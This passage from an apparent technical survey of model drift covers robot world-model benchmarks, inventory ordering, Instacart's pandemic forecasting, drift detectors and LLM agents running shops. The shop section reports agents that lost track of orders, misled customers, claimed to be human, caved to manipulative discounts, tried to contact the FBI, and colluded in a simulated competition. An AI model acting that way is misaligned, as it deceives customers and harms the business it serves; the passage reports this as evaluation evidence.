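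All the models predicted the arm or hand much better than the object. In the first 30 seconds on the G2 under human control, Cosmos 3 scored 89 for the arm's position and 45 for the object's, while IRASim scored 79 and 29. The recorded movements largely determine where the arm goes, but the object's path depends on contact and friction. In one drawer test, the generated arm movement scored 81 for position but the outcome scored zero, because the video showed the drawer still open when the robot had closed it.

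Outcome and position scores also diverged in the episodes where a learned policy ran the robot. IRASim had the highest outcome score, 62 against 57 for GE-Sim 2.0, although the margins of error overlap. GE-Sim 2.0 scored far higher on position, 79 against 52. A video that closely follows the robot's movements is therefore weak evidence that the object ended up where the video shows it.

Accuracy also falls over longer runs, because the model bases each new stretch of video on images it generated earlier. GE-Sim 2.0's average on the G2 fell from 86 over the first 10 seconds to 63 over two minutes. Cosmos 3 led the remaining models for the first minute, but IRASim overtook it at 70 seconds. A developer who compared these two models on half-minute clips could choose the worse one for a two-minute task.

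### How, where and when a policy fails: WorldFailBench

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), also from October, kept the feedback between the policy and the video. It ran the same policies from matching starting scenes in up to seven world models and in a reference environment, then compared the failures. The reference was usually a conventional simulator, either RoboTwin, which has two robot arms, or LIBERO, which has one. A smaller test used a real humanoid robot, the G1, instead.

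The *failure reason* test separates planning errors, such as reaching for the wrong object, from execution errors, such as dropping the right one. Suppose a policy makes planning errors in 10% of real attempts and execution errors in 30%, while the world model shows 30% and 10%. The success rate is 60% in both cases, but the world model is wrong by 20 percentage points on each type of error. A developer who relied on its video might work on the policy's planning when the main problem is its grip.

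On RoboTwin, the average error in these frequencies ranged from 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points across the seven models. When Zhang and colleagues ran the simulator a second time, the results differed by only 6.1 points, so chance explains only a small part of the error.

The *failure stage* test compares the stages of a task at which policies fail in the simulator and in a model's videos. In one RoboTwin task, the robot has to arrange three blocks by size. With one policy, 66% of the simulator's attempts failed at grasping the small block and 16% at placing a block. In DreamDojo's videos, the figures were 6% and 46%. Even DW05, the model that best tracked the differences in success rate between policies, had a correlation with the simulator of only 0.05 for failure stages, compared with 0.60 for success rates. The correlation between two runs of the simulator was 0.90 for failure stages and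 0.94 for success rates.

The *failure boundary* test looks for small changes in a scene that make a policy much less reliable. The researchers moved, turned or resized one object in steps, and ran the policy ten times at each step. On RoboTwin, they selected 60 pairs of neighbouring steps whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points, then remeasured the rates with fresh runs. In one pair, turning a bottle from −60° to −80° cut the policy's success rate from 100% to zero. For the same turn, the success rate rose in four of the seven world models, stayed the same in one, and fell by only 20 points in two.

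Across 420 comparisons (seven models on 60 pairs), the models understated the change in success rate 95.2% of the time. This figure probably makes them look somewhat worse than they are, because the pairs were chosen for sharp changes in the simulator's success rate. No model can overstate a fall from 100% to zero, so even random errors would mostly be understatements. But the models also often got the direction of the change wrong. The best scores for identifying the less reliable condition were 69% for changes of position, 59% for orientation and 76% for size, each achieved by a different model. Repeated simulator runs agreed in 95 to 100% of cases.

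A world model can understate the effect of a change and still be too pessimistic about a policy. In a LIBERO task, turning a book from 40° to 50° cut the policy's success rate in the real simulator from 100% to 70%, but three world models gave a success rate of zero at both angles. This error might keep a useful policy off the robot, which is wasteful but safer than approving a bad one.

Both headline figures measure disagreement with a simulator, which has its own sim-to-real gap. On the real G1, the six models' average errors in predicting failure frequency were somewhat smaller, from 9.2 to 23.6 points on two household tasks. The researchers did not test failure boundaries on the real robot, so it is still unknown how well these models predict a sudden loss of reliability on hardware.

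### Evidence that world models rank policies well

Other studies found that world models can still show which policies are better. Quevedo and colleagues first checked this against a conventional simulator in 2025. A later version, *WorldGym* (Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), compared the world model's results with those of real robots. Success rates in the world model correlated highly with the real ones, and policies of different versions, sizes and stages of training ranked in the same order in both.

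*Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) describes part of this test. Each policy attempts 17 tasks from 10 starting images per task, and a vision-language model judges each attempt from three frames, at the start, middle and end. Three frames are unlikely to show how an attempt failed, but they may be enough to compare success rates.

*RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) reports even stronger agreement with real robots, with a correlation of 0.989 between generated and real results and 0.970 between the rankings. These figures support using video world models to choose which policies to try on hardware.

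Ma and colleagues' benchmark, WMBench, provides weaker support. It pairs generated attempts with real ones across eight types of task. They found that success rates in their own world model, GigaWorld-1, followed the real rates more closely than those in three models from a public competition, which often overestimated success. However, the 14.9% improvement they highlight is in an average of six video scores, such as image quality and the accuracy of the arm's path, and does not directly measure how well the model ranks policies. They also found that a completely still video could score well for background consistency even though it did not respond to any action. They say video models still underestimate failures that depend on contact.

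Even the best-ranked policy may not be reliable enough for a production line. A robot that handles 1,000 parts a day and succeeds with 96% of them would still fail 40 times a day. The harm depends on whether it leaves a part in the bin or drops one into a machine.

### How a correct ranking can hide failures

A world model can rank policies correctly even if the success rates it predicts are all too high. Suppose a gripper has to close within 5 mm of a fruit's centre to hold it, but the world model shows a successful grasp whenever the gripper comes within 20 mm. Three policies aim at the centre, and their errors follow bell curves with standard deviations of 5 mm for policy A, 10 mm for B and 20 mm for C.

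Now suppose the camera mount slips, which shifts every grasp 10 mm to one side.

| Policy | Real success before the slip | World model before the slip | Real success after the slip | World model after the slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 68% | 100% | 16% | 98% |
| B | 38% | 95% | 24% | 84% |
| C | 20% | 68% | 17% | 62% |

Before the slip, the world model ranks the policies correctly, so its rank correlation is perfect, because more accurate aiming helps in both the model and reality. But it overstates every success rate, and a developer who required 90% success would approve both A and B.

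After the slip, A's real success rate falls by 52 percentage points, while its success rate in the model falls by 2. The model's ranking of the policies is also wrong now. In reality, A is now the worst policy, because its precise aim takes it to nearly the same wrong place every time, while the less precise policies sometimes hit the fruit by luck.

The ranking before the slip is therefore a weak predictor of the ranking after it. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) similarly notes that a world model tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new states or exploits an error in the model.

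Real attempts under the changed conditions can expose the problem quickly. With the slipped camera, policy A would fail about eight of ten real attempts, but the world model predicts that ten attempts would usually produce no failures.

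## Stock and deliveries: ordering systems when demand or lead times change

An automatic ordering system's mistakes take time to appear because the goods it orders today arrive days or weeks later. A robot with a slipped camera mount, by contrast, starts dropping fruit at once. Here the plant is a shop or warehouse, and the controller is the ordering rule. The rule's model consists of a demand forecast and a *lead time*, the delay between placing an order and receiving the goods.

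### From a forecast to a purchase

Suppose customers want an average of 100 units of a product a day, with a standard deviation of 20, and each day's demand is independent of the last. Every evening the system checks the stock and places an order, which arrives four evenings later. Goods ordered on Monday evening therefore go on sale on Saturday. Tuesday's order goes on sale on Sunday, so after Monday's order, the stock on the shelf and on its way has to last five days, from Tuesday to Saturday.

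The system calculates the order as follows:

1. Expected demand over the five days is 5 × 100 = 500.
2. The standard deviation of that total is 20 × √5 = 44.7, because busy and quiet days partly cancel out.
3. To cover demand 95% of the time, the system adds a *safety stock* of 1.645 standard deviations, or about 74 units.
4. The sum, 574, is the *order-up-to level*.
5. The order is 574 minus the stock on the shelf and on its way. With 130 units on the shelf and 340 on the way, the system orders 104.

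The 95% target usually comes from a comparison of costs. In one rule that Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Inventory Management*, tested at Amazon, the target is

(p − c) / (p − c + c(1 − γ)),

where p is the selling price, c is the purchase cost and c(1 − γ) is the cost of tying up money in an unsold unit for one period. For an item that costs $10 and sells for $12, with a γ of 0.99, the target is 2/2.1, or 95%.

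### When deliveries take six days

If the supplier starts taking six days to deliver, the stock has to last seven days. Customers want 700 units on average over that period, with a standard deviation of 52.9. A level of 574 covers that demand only about 1% of the time. The correct level is 787.

The software still reports 95% because it calculates the figure from the stored lead time of four days and does not count empty shelves. Checking the forecast would not reveal the problem, because demand has not changed and the forecast's errors look normal. The first sign of trouble is a delivery that fails to arrive on the fourth evening, which the system will not detect unless it compares expected and actual arrival dates.

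The 1% figure assumes that disappointed customers wait, so each day's shortage carries over to the next. But Madeka and colleagues cite surveys in which only 15 to 23% of customers were willing to delay a purchase. If all disappointed customers go elsewhere, the shop can sell at most 574/7 = 82 units a day, because it now takes seven days to replace each unit sold. Losing 18% of sales is bad, but much milder than the 1% figure suggests.

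The sales records then understate demand, because they show only what the shop sold, so a forecast fitted to them would drop from 100 towards 82. The order-up-to level would fall to 5 × 82 + 74 = 484, which supports only 69 sales a day, and the next forecast would be lower still. Amazon's researchers correct for this with page views. If customers viewed a product's page 400 times while it was out of stock, and 5% of views normally lead to a sale, the researchers add 20 units to the recorded demand. This correction could overstate demand in a shortage, when a few anxious customers may keep reloading the page.

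A planner can also allow for uncertain lead times. If the lead time has a standard deviation of one day, the standard deviation in step 2 becomes √(5 × 20² + 100² × 1²) = 110, and the level rises to 680. The shop then always holds about 106 extra units. This works well for occasional late deliveries, but if the lead time settles at six days, 680 units cover demand only about 35% of the time.

### The spring of 2020

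The COVID-19 pandemic changed demand and supply within days, so it tested many forecasting systems at once. The best-documented case is Instacart, a North American company whose workers collect groceries from other companies' stores and deliver them. Its model predicts whether a product will be on the shelf when the worker arrives, rather than ordering stock. The app uses the prediction to decide what to offer and when to suggest a replacement.

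*How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020) reports that Instacart's model for predicting whether products were in stock fell from 93% accuracy to 61%, starting in mid-March. The model had learned from weeks when people bought toilet paper only occasionally, and then customers emptied the shelves. The same product in the same store now had a different chance of being in stock, which is concept drift. Instacart's *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic* put the company's order volume at 500% above the previous year's.

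Vanian does not define the accuracy measure, and the drop may partly reflect emptier shelves. A useless model that always predicts "in stock" would be 93% accurate when 93% of items are in stock and 61% accurate when 61% are. The drop is evidence that the predictions stopped matching what stores had in stock, but it is weaker evidence about how good the model was before.

Instacart's engineers cut the training data from several weeks to at most ten days, updated the predictions every hour instead of every three hours, and retuned the model's settings. By June the measure had recovered to about 85%. The shorter window makes estimates less precise. If workers look for an item once a day and find it 80% of the time, ten days of records give an estimate with a standard error of 13 percentage points, compared with 6 points for forty days. But a forty-day window would still include records from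 before the change more than a month after it happened.

In a later account, *How Instacart's Item Availability Evolved Over the Pandemic*, Instacart says that its models adapted slowly because they needed many observations. Engineers therefore added adjustable thresholds. If the app normally offers items with a predicted availability above 70%, staff can raise that to 85% in a crisis without retraining the model. A single threshold works only if the model still ranks items correctly. Suppose it gives toilet paper 95% and tinned fruit 90%, when the true figures are 10% and 90%. Any threshold that removes the toilet paper also removes the fruit. To allow for this, Instacart let staff set separate thresholds by retailer, location and product category.

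The company also reports smaller spikes in cancelled orders during floods in New York and during baby formula shortages, so the problem did not end with the pandemic.

### The bullwhip effect

Retraining a forecasting model more quickly can cause problems further up the supply chain, because ordering rules tend to amplify changes in demand as those changes pass from shops to factories. Jay Forrester described this effect in 1961, and economists now call it the *bullwhip effect*.

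Suppose a shop, a wholesaler and a factory all use the ordering rule above. Each forecasts demand as the average of the last five days and keeps its safety stock fixed. Customer demand rises from 100 to 110 units a day and stays there. For five days, the shop's forecast rises by 2 a day, so its order-up-to level rises by 10 a day, and it orders 110 + 10 = 120 units a day. The wholesaler treats these orders as its demand and applies the same rule, and so does the factory when it buys materials.

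| Units per day | Before | Days 1–5 | Days 6–10 | Days 11–15 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers want | 100 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Shop orders | 100 | 120 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Wholesaler orders | 100 | 140 | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| Factory orders | 100 | 180 | 60 | 120 | 110 |

A 10% rise in customer demand becomes an 80% rise in the factory's orders, which then fall to 40% below their starting level. Something similar happened after the bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. Firms throughout the economy ran down their stocks, and sales swung most at the firms furthest from the final customer.

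Delays make the effect stronger. When the shop's system updates its delivery time to six days, it raises its level from 574 to 787 and orders 213 extra units at once. This is the right correction for one shop, but if 50 such shops share a supplier that makes 5,000 units a day, they order more than 10,000 extra units, over two days' output. The lead time then grows again, and the systems order still more.

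A simulator that replays past demand and lead times does not capture how orders affect delivery times. The 213 extra units arrive on schedule no matter how many shops order them, so an ordering policy that overreacts to delays may look excellent in simulation.

### Ordering policies trained on past records

Madeka and colleagues trained Amazon's policy in a simulator of this kind, which replayed each product's history of demand, prices, costs and lead times while the policy chose the orders. They assumed that the orders never influence that history.

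This assumption makes learning much easier, because it lets researchers test any number of policies against the same records. With N independent products, K candidate policies and T weeks, the estimated total reward of every policy is, with probability 1 − δ, within

RT √(ln(2K/δ) / 2N)

of the true figure, where R is the range of possible weekly rewards. For 80,000 products, a million policies and a δ of 0.05, the error is at most about 1% of the possible range. Without the assumption, the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the number of weeks.

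The proof requires the products to be independent, but a pandemic or a port closure affects thousands of them together. For such events, 80,000 products observed over the same two years are closer to one sample than to 80,000. Amazon's records ran from April 2017 to August 2019, so they did not cover a pandemic.

In the final 19 weeks of those records, the policy earned 79.3% as much as an ideal buyer who knew the future, compared with 65.5% for a standard order-up-to rule. The policy therefore earned 21% more than the standard rule, although the paper's text gives 23%. An adjusted version of the standard rule reached 74.3%, so the policy earned only about 7% more than the best hand-written rule.

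The simulator drew lead times from forecasts, because actual lead times were missing for weeks without orders, and it assumed that suppliers always delivered the full quantity. Madeka and colleagues warn that such differences from reality could erase the apparent improvement. For example, a policy that always buys too much might do better in reality if suppliers often deliver less than Amazon orders. They suggest constantly recalibrating the simulator.

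They also ran a 26-week real-world trial, randomly assigning 10,000 products to either the learned policy or Amazon's existing ordering system. The learned policy held about 12% less stock (give or take 6 percentage points), with no detectable change in revenue. This is strong evidence that the policy transferred to the real supply chain at that scale. It is much weaker evidence on whether orders affect lead times, because a few thousand products are probably too small a part of Amazon's purchases to slow its suppliers. Applying the policy to the whole catalogue might slow them. Holding less stock also leaves a smaller buffer when deliveries slow down.

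*Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025), a later Amazon paper, extended the approach to perishable goods, products with two suppliers and the removal of excess stock. The policies use only information that a buyer would have had at the time. The researchers report that building known features of good ordering rules into a policy can make it more robust on new data. They also apply the method to conditions that change over time, but call that example illustrative.

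Such results are hard to compare. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Networks* (2023) noted that inventory research had no widely accepted set of test problems. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a test for vending machines. An agent built on a large language model (LLM) runs 20 simulated machines for 180 days, choosing products, prices, orders and restocking visits. Four of the five agents tested did worse than a rule-based ordering system.

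Shi and colleagues built the simulator from six months of sales by a Chinese vending company and checked it on eight weeks of sales they had held back. It reproduced total sales to within 0.7%. For individual machines in individual weeks, the errors added up to 47% of sales, compared with 56% for a forecast that repeated the previous month's average. However, they checked it only at standard prices. They themselves chose how customers in the simulator respond to price changes, and an agent can exploit a wrong choice.

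A 10% price cut on a drink that costs the seller 6 yuan and sells for 10 reduces the profit per drink from 4 yuan to 3. If the *price elasticity* is 3, within the simulator's range of 2.4 to 3.5, sales of that drink rise by about 37% and total profit rises by 3%. If real customers have an elasticity of 1.5, sales rise by only 17% and total profit falls by 12%.

AutoVend also leaves out the changes that matter most here. Every order arrives after exactly three days, and demand always returns to the same average after random swings. A fixed ordering rule should do well under these conditions. An LLM agent might have an advantage when a supplier emails to say that deliveries will be late, but this test can't show whether it does.

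### Simulated and real shops run by language models

Andon Labs, an AI safety company, has run LLM agents in both simulated and real shops, which allows an unusually direct comparison. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave each agent $500 and a simulated vending machine with a daily fee of $2. The agent emailed suppliers, another LLM wrote the suppliers' replies, and a second agent restocked the machine. A formula determined sales from the price, weather, season and choice of products.

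The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock over five runs, compared with $844 for one person who tried the task for five hours. But in its worst run it sold nothing. The agent thought an order had arrived when it hadn't yet, failed to restock the machine, declared the business closed and tried to contact the FBI about the continuing daily fee. These breakdowns were not clearly linked to when the model's memory filled up.

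In 2025 Andon Labs and the AI company Anthropic put a newer model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the model ordered more stock when supplies ran low, but it lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. By August, Andon Labs had seven real vending machines, and its *Safety Report August 2025* says that none of the agents had made a meaningful profit.

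The company has since moved on to larger businesses. AP's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental* (2026) describes a Stockholm café where people make the coffee and an agent based on Google's Gemini manages the stock. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* and PC Gamer's *Google AI bot put in charge of Swedish coffee shop* list some of the agent's ordering mistakes.

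| Failure | In the 2025 simulation | In a real shop |
|---|---|---|
| Losing track of orders | Acted as if goods had arrived early | Gave customers false information about special orders (Andon Labs) |
| Irregular or repeated orders | Bought more instead of using the storeroom | Placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours (PYMNTS); ordered too much bread on some days and none on others (PC Gamer) |
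| Losing touch with the task | Tried to contact the FBI | Claimed to be a person in a blue blazer (Anthropic) |
| Giving in to customers | Impossible, since a formula replaced the customers | Gave discounts and free goods (Anthropic) |
| Ignoring physical limits | Barely tested | Ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove (PYMNTS) |

The simulation predicted the failures of memory and record-keeping fairly well. Its customers could not ask for lower prices, so it missed the costliest failure in the office shop, which was selling too cheaply to people who asked. Anthropic's staff were unusually difficult customers who enjoyed trying to trick the agent, so an ordinary shop might have lost less. Even so, a developer cannot learn how an agent will handle negotiation from a simulator that leaves it out.

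Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which newer models had better tools and constant access to the purchase price of each item. Anthropic also made the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with a loss became rare. A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped less. It cut discounts by about 80% but tripled refunds, and it approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots, much as the members of an ensemble can make the same mistake.

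Some of the improvement may have come from the customers, since Anthropic says its staff had begun to tire of haggling. Anthropic then let *Wall Street Journal* reporters try the system, and Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recounts that they talked an agent into giving away its entire stock. New customers can bring back a failure that seemed to have gone away.

Real shops exposed gaps in Andon Labs' first simulation, and the company used that experience to build a harder one. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the new version adds dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and demands for refunds. The late deliveries make it a better test of drift than the first. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000 in the simulated year. In an August 2026 test with three competing models, the best, Claude Opus 5, finished with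 an average of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Competition lowers prices, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

### When a shortage becomes dangerous

In most of these cases the harm is financial. The Stockholm café wasted $106 on delivery fees for its ten orders, and on some days it had no sandwiches. Instacart's customers went without an item or accepted a substitute. People can usually check large purchases before they go through, and Anthropic's agent could not pay suppliers without a human.

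A shortage threatens safety when people can neither wait for the product nor use something else. This is true of many medicines and may be true of baby formula. The usual cost calculation works poorly for these products because it counts only the seller's losses. Suppose a pharmacy buys a medicine for $10 and sells it for $10.20. With a γ of 0.99, the formula for the target gives 0.2/0.3, or 67%, so the system would let the medicine run short a third of the time, even if a missed dose could kill the patient. Someone has to set the target for that medicine according to the harm to patients, then check that the stock on the shelf meets it.

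Spare parts pose a further problem because plants rarely order them. Suppose a chemical plant uses two level transmitters of one type a year, at random times. It starts with two spares and orders a replacement whenever it uses one. With a lead time of three months, a spare is available 91% of the time when one is needed. If the lead time grows to nine months, that falls to 56%. With only about two orders a year, the planners may not discover the change until they are waiting for a part. If a transmitter fails while no spare is available, the plant must shut down or run without the measurement. Running a tower without a reliable level reading can be dangerous, as it was at Texas City.

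Late deliveries can also cause drift in the plant. If a resin supplier is late and the ordering system switches to another, the moulding machine receives a material that its quality model was not trained on. The ordering system would record the switch as a success because the resin arrived on time.

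## Drift detectors: how they work and how they score in tests

A *drift detector* is an algorithm that checks a model or its data for signs of change, such as the effects of a new resin, and raises an alarm when it finds them. Some detectors monitor the model's errors, which requires data on actual outcomes. Others compare the model's recent inputs with older ones and don't need outcomes. Khan and Sadaoui point out that errors are easier to interpret because they directly show how well the model is doing. Input comparisons can reveal a change before the predictions get worse, but they tend to produce more false alarms.

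A controller that predicts a temperature one minute ahead can compare the prediction with the outcome a minute later, but a quality model's predictions may go unchecked for days until laboratory results arrive.

### CUSUM: adding up small errors

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, dates from 1954 and is still in wide use. Let y_i be the i-th residual, minus its normal average and divided by its normal standard deviation. In normal running, y_i then has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. CUSUM keeps two sums, which both start at zero, and updates them with every reading:

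C⁺_i = max(0, C⁺_{i−1} + y_i − k)

C⁻_i = max(0, C⁻_{i−1} − y_i − k)

A two-sided CUSUM detector keeps two running sums of a model's residuals and raises an alarm when either sum exceeds a threshold h. The upper sum detects a rise in the residuals, and the lower sum detects a fall. Subtracting a constant k from each sum at every step keeps ordinary noise from building up. Engineers usually set k to half the shift they want to catch quickly.

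With k = 0.5 and h = 5, if the residuals rise by one standard deviation, the upper sum grows by an average of 0.5 per reading, so it should pass 5 after about 10 readings. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the exact averages and compares CUSUM with EWMA, a moving average explained below, and with a simple limit that sounds an alarm when a single reading is more than three standard deviations from normal.

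| Shift (standard deviations) | CUSUM | EWMA | Single-reading limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 465 | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 40 | 155 |
| 1 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 44 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The figures are the average number of readings before an alarm. The single-reading limit is best for large jumps but very slow to detect small ones.

At one reading a minute, one false alarm every 465 readings is about one every eight hours. A plant that monitors 100 residuals this way would have a false alarm about every five minutes. Raising h from 5 to 8 reduces the rate for each residual to roughly one false alarm per 9,500 readings, or about one a week, but a shift of one standard deviation then takes about 16 readings to catch instead of 10. These figures assume that the noise in a residual is independent from one reading to the next. Errors in plant readings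 taken a minute apart are often in the same direction, which makes false alarms more frequent.

Wear and fouling usually cause a slow ramp instead of a jump. Suppose the residuals rise by 0.01 standard deviations per reading. Without noise, the upper sum stays at zero through the 50th reading, when the drift reaches 0.5. It then grows by 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on, and first exceeds 5 at the 82nd reading, when the residuals are 0.82 standard deviations too high. Noise makes the alarm come earlier on average, because random high readings add to the sum before the drift alone would.

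If the ramp is ten times slower, CUSUM would raise its alarm at the 600th reading in noise-free data. In noisy data, CUSUM with these settings would probably raise a false alarm before then, so an engineer would have trouble telling a real alarm from a false one.

The detector also has to use residuals from the uncorrected model. Many controllers, including the one in the reactor example, add the latest residual to the next prediction. With the ramp of 0.01 per reading, each corrected prediction would be off by only 0.01, so the sums would never grow, however far the plant had drifted.

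### Other detectors that monitor errors

*EWMA*, the exponentially weighted moving average, gives recent readings more weight:

z_i = λy_i + (1 − λ)z_{i−1}.

EWMA raises an alarm when z_i moves more than L of its own standard deviations from zero. The table above uses λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938, which give EWMA the same false alarm rate as CUSUM. With these settings, CUSUM detects a shift of half a standard deviation slightly faster, while EWMA detects larger shifts slightly faster.

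Estaji, Götzinger and colleagues at TU Wien found a similar pattern in *Evaluation of Drift Detection Algorithms in the Condition Monitoring Domain* (2025). They varied the noise, drift speed and outliers in synthetic data modelled on a real manufacturing process. EWMA did better on average, but CUSUM was better at detecting very small drifts. Both methods assume that the normal average never changes, so a planned change of product can trigger them if the model does not predict its effects. The researchers also explored versions that adjust over time, though a detector that adjusts too readily could treat slow drift as normal.

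*Page–Hinkley* is closely related to CUSUM and compares each value with a running average of all values so far. Engineers therefore do not have to supply a normal average, but a long, slow drift also shifts the running average.

*DDM*, the drift detection method, is for models whose predictions are simply right or wrong. After i outcomes with an error rate of p_i, it calculates the standard error

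s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i)

and stores the values p_min and s_min from the moment when p_i + s_i was lowest. It issues a warning when p_i + s_i reaches p_min + 2s_min and an alarm when it reaches p_min + 3s_min. According to *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), DDM was the first detector with separate warning and drift levels.

Suppose a quality model has been wrong about 2% of 1,000 parts when wear raises its error rate to 6%. Ignoring noise, DDM gives a warning after about 120 more parts and an alarm after about 275. If the model had already inspected 10,000 parts, the alarm would take about 740 more parts, because DDM averages over the whole period and the earlier results dilute the new errors. *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift* (2012) describes a method that avoids some of this delay by applying EWMA to the record of right and wrong predictions.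 The method also lets the user set the false alarm rate.

*ADWIN*, short for adaptive windowing, adjusts how far back it looks. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it to keep a long history while the data are stable and to drop old data after a change. It works on values between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one:

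1. Add the newest value to the window.
2. Consider every way of cutting the window into an older part with n₀ values and a newer part with n₁, and calculate the averages μ₀ and μ₁.
3. If |μ₀ − μ₁| ≥ ε for any cut, raise an alarm and drop the oldest values until no cut meets this condition.

The threshold is

ε = √(ln(4n/δ) / 2m),

where n = n₀ + n₁ and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁. The user chooses δ, which limits the probability of a false alarm at each step.

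This guarantee means that ADWIN needs a lot of data to detect a change. With a δ of 0.002, it needs about 11,000 outcomes on each side of the change to detect a rise in the error rate from 2% to 6%. A refinement that accounts for the variance of the data reduces this to about 2,500 on each side, or to about 1,000 after the change if the earlier record is very long. A long earlier record therefore helps ADWIN detect a change sooner, but it slows DDM.

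A detector finds drift much faster when it uses the size of each error than when it records only whether the model was right. Suppose the quality model is wrong when a part's length exceeds the prediction by more than 2.05 standard deviations, which happens 2% of the time. If wear makes all parts half a standard deviation longer, the error rate rises to 6%. CUSUM applied to the lengths detects the change after 38 parts on average, compared with at least 275 for DDM. With h raised to 8, CUSUM still takes only about 84.

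### Comparing inputs

The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* compares two sets of readings from one sensor. For each value x, it calculates the share of readings at or below x in the older and newer sets, F_old(x) and F_new(x), then finds the largest gap:

D = max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|.

If half of the older melt temperatures were at or below 220°C but only 35% of the newer ones are, D is at least 0.15. With 500 independent readings in each set, D would exceed 0.086 by chance about 5% of the time, so the test gives an alarm. A plant that runs this test on 100 stable sensors should therefore expect about five false alarms each time.

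*Maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, compares many sensors at once. It measures the similarity of two sets of readings a and b by

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical readings and close to 0 for very different ones. The distance σ sets how quickly the similarity falls. With a and a′ drawn from the older data and b and b′ from the newer data,

MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b).

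If two sets of data have the same distribution, the terms of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) roughly cancel. If two pressures that used to rise and fall together begin to move in opposite directions, but each stays within its usual range, MMD would rise. Separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the two sensors would miss the change.

### Why the inputs can mislead

Input drift is often harmless. The reactor model T = 60 + 2u is correct for a clean reactor at feeds of both 20 and 15 tonnes per hour. If the operator cuts the feed from 20 to 15, an input detector should raise an alarm, but the model needs no repair.

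Concept drift can occur without a change in the inputs. In the fouled reactor, the feed was still 20 at first, so a detector that monitored only the feed would not have detected the drift at that point. Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024) state in *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors* that a detector that uses only inputs cannot find a change in p(y|x) unless the inputs change too.

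Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) tested this limit in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, using a survey of mental health among technology workers. Their model predicted whether a person had sought treatment, mainly from whether the illness interfered with work. They then simulated new respondents and gradually weakened the link between interference and treatment to as little as half its original strength, without changing the answers used as inputs. The model's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were right, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70.

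Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the three most important inputs never gave a significant result. Another common measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, crossed its alarm threshold at 14 of the 21 steps, but the alarms had no clear relation to the size of the drift. With 22 inputs to check, chance alone was enough to produce these alarms. The experiment deliberately kept the inputs fixed, whereas a real change in a plant would often disturb at least one of them. Still, it shows that the absence of alarms from an input detector is weak evidence that a model is working.

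### When outcomes arrive late or not at all

Lafrance and colleagues also tested an error-based alarm on the same simulated drift, which lasted about five weeks. When outcomes were available immediately, the alarm first sounded after about 10 days. When they arrived a week late, it first sounded around day 17, and when they arrived a month late, it never sounded during the simulation. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes the same problem in financial decisions, where a model may run for months before anyone learns whether it was right.

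Missing outcomes can distort a measured error rate more than late ones do. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that a delay unrelated to either the model's decision or the true outcome only makes the measured rate out of date. If the decision determines which outcomes people check, the measured rate may be wrong no matter how long they wait.

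Suppose a model inspects 10,000 parts and rejects 200. Inspectors check only the rejected parts and find that 180 are defective. A worn tool then makes 400 of the 9,800 passed parts defective in a way the model cannot recognise. The inspectors still find 180 defective parts among 200 rejects, so an error-based detector receives the same data as before. Checking 100 passed parts at random would reveal about four defective parts.

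Even random checks detect drift slowly if they are rare. The table shows this for a factory that tests one part in 50, using the earlier example in which wear raises the model's error rate from 2% to 6%.

| Detector | Test results needed after the change | Parts made in that time |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM on measured lengths | 38 | 1,900 |
| EWMA on measured lengths | 40 | 2,000 |
| DDM on right or wrong predictions | 275 to 740 | About 14,000 to 37,000 |
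| ADWIN on right or wrong predictions | 1,000 to 2,500 | 50,000 to 125,000 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov or MMD on inputs | None | Depends on whether the inputs change |

If the laboratory takes a week to return results, Page–Hinkley and every detector in the table except the last pair raise their alarms a week later. The detectors allow different numbers of false alarms, so the table is not a strict ranking.

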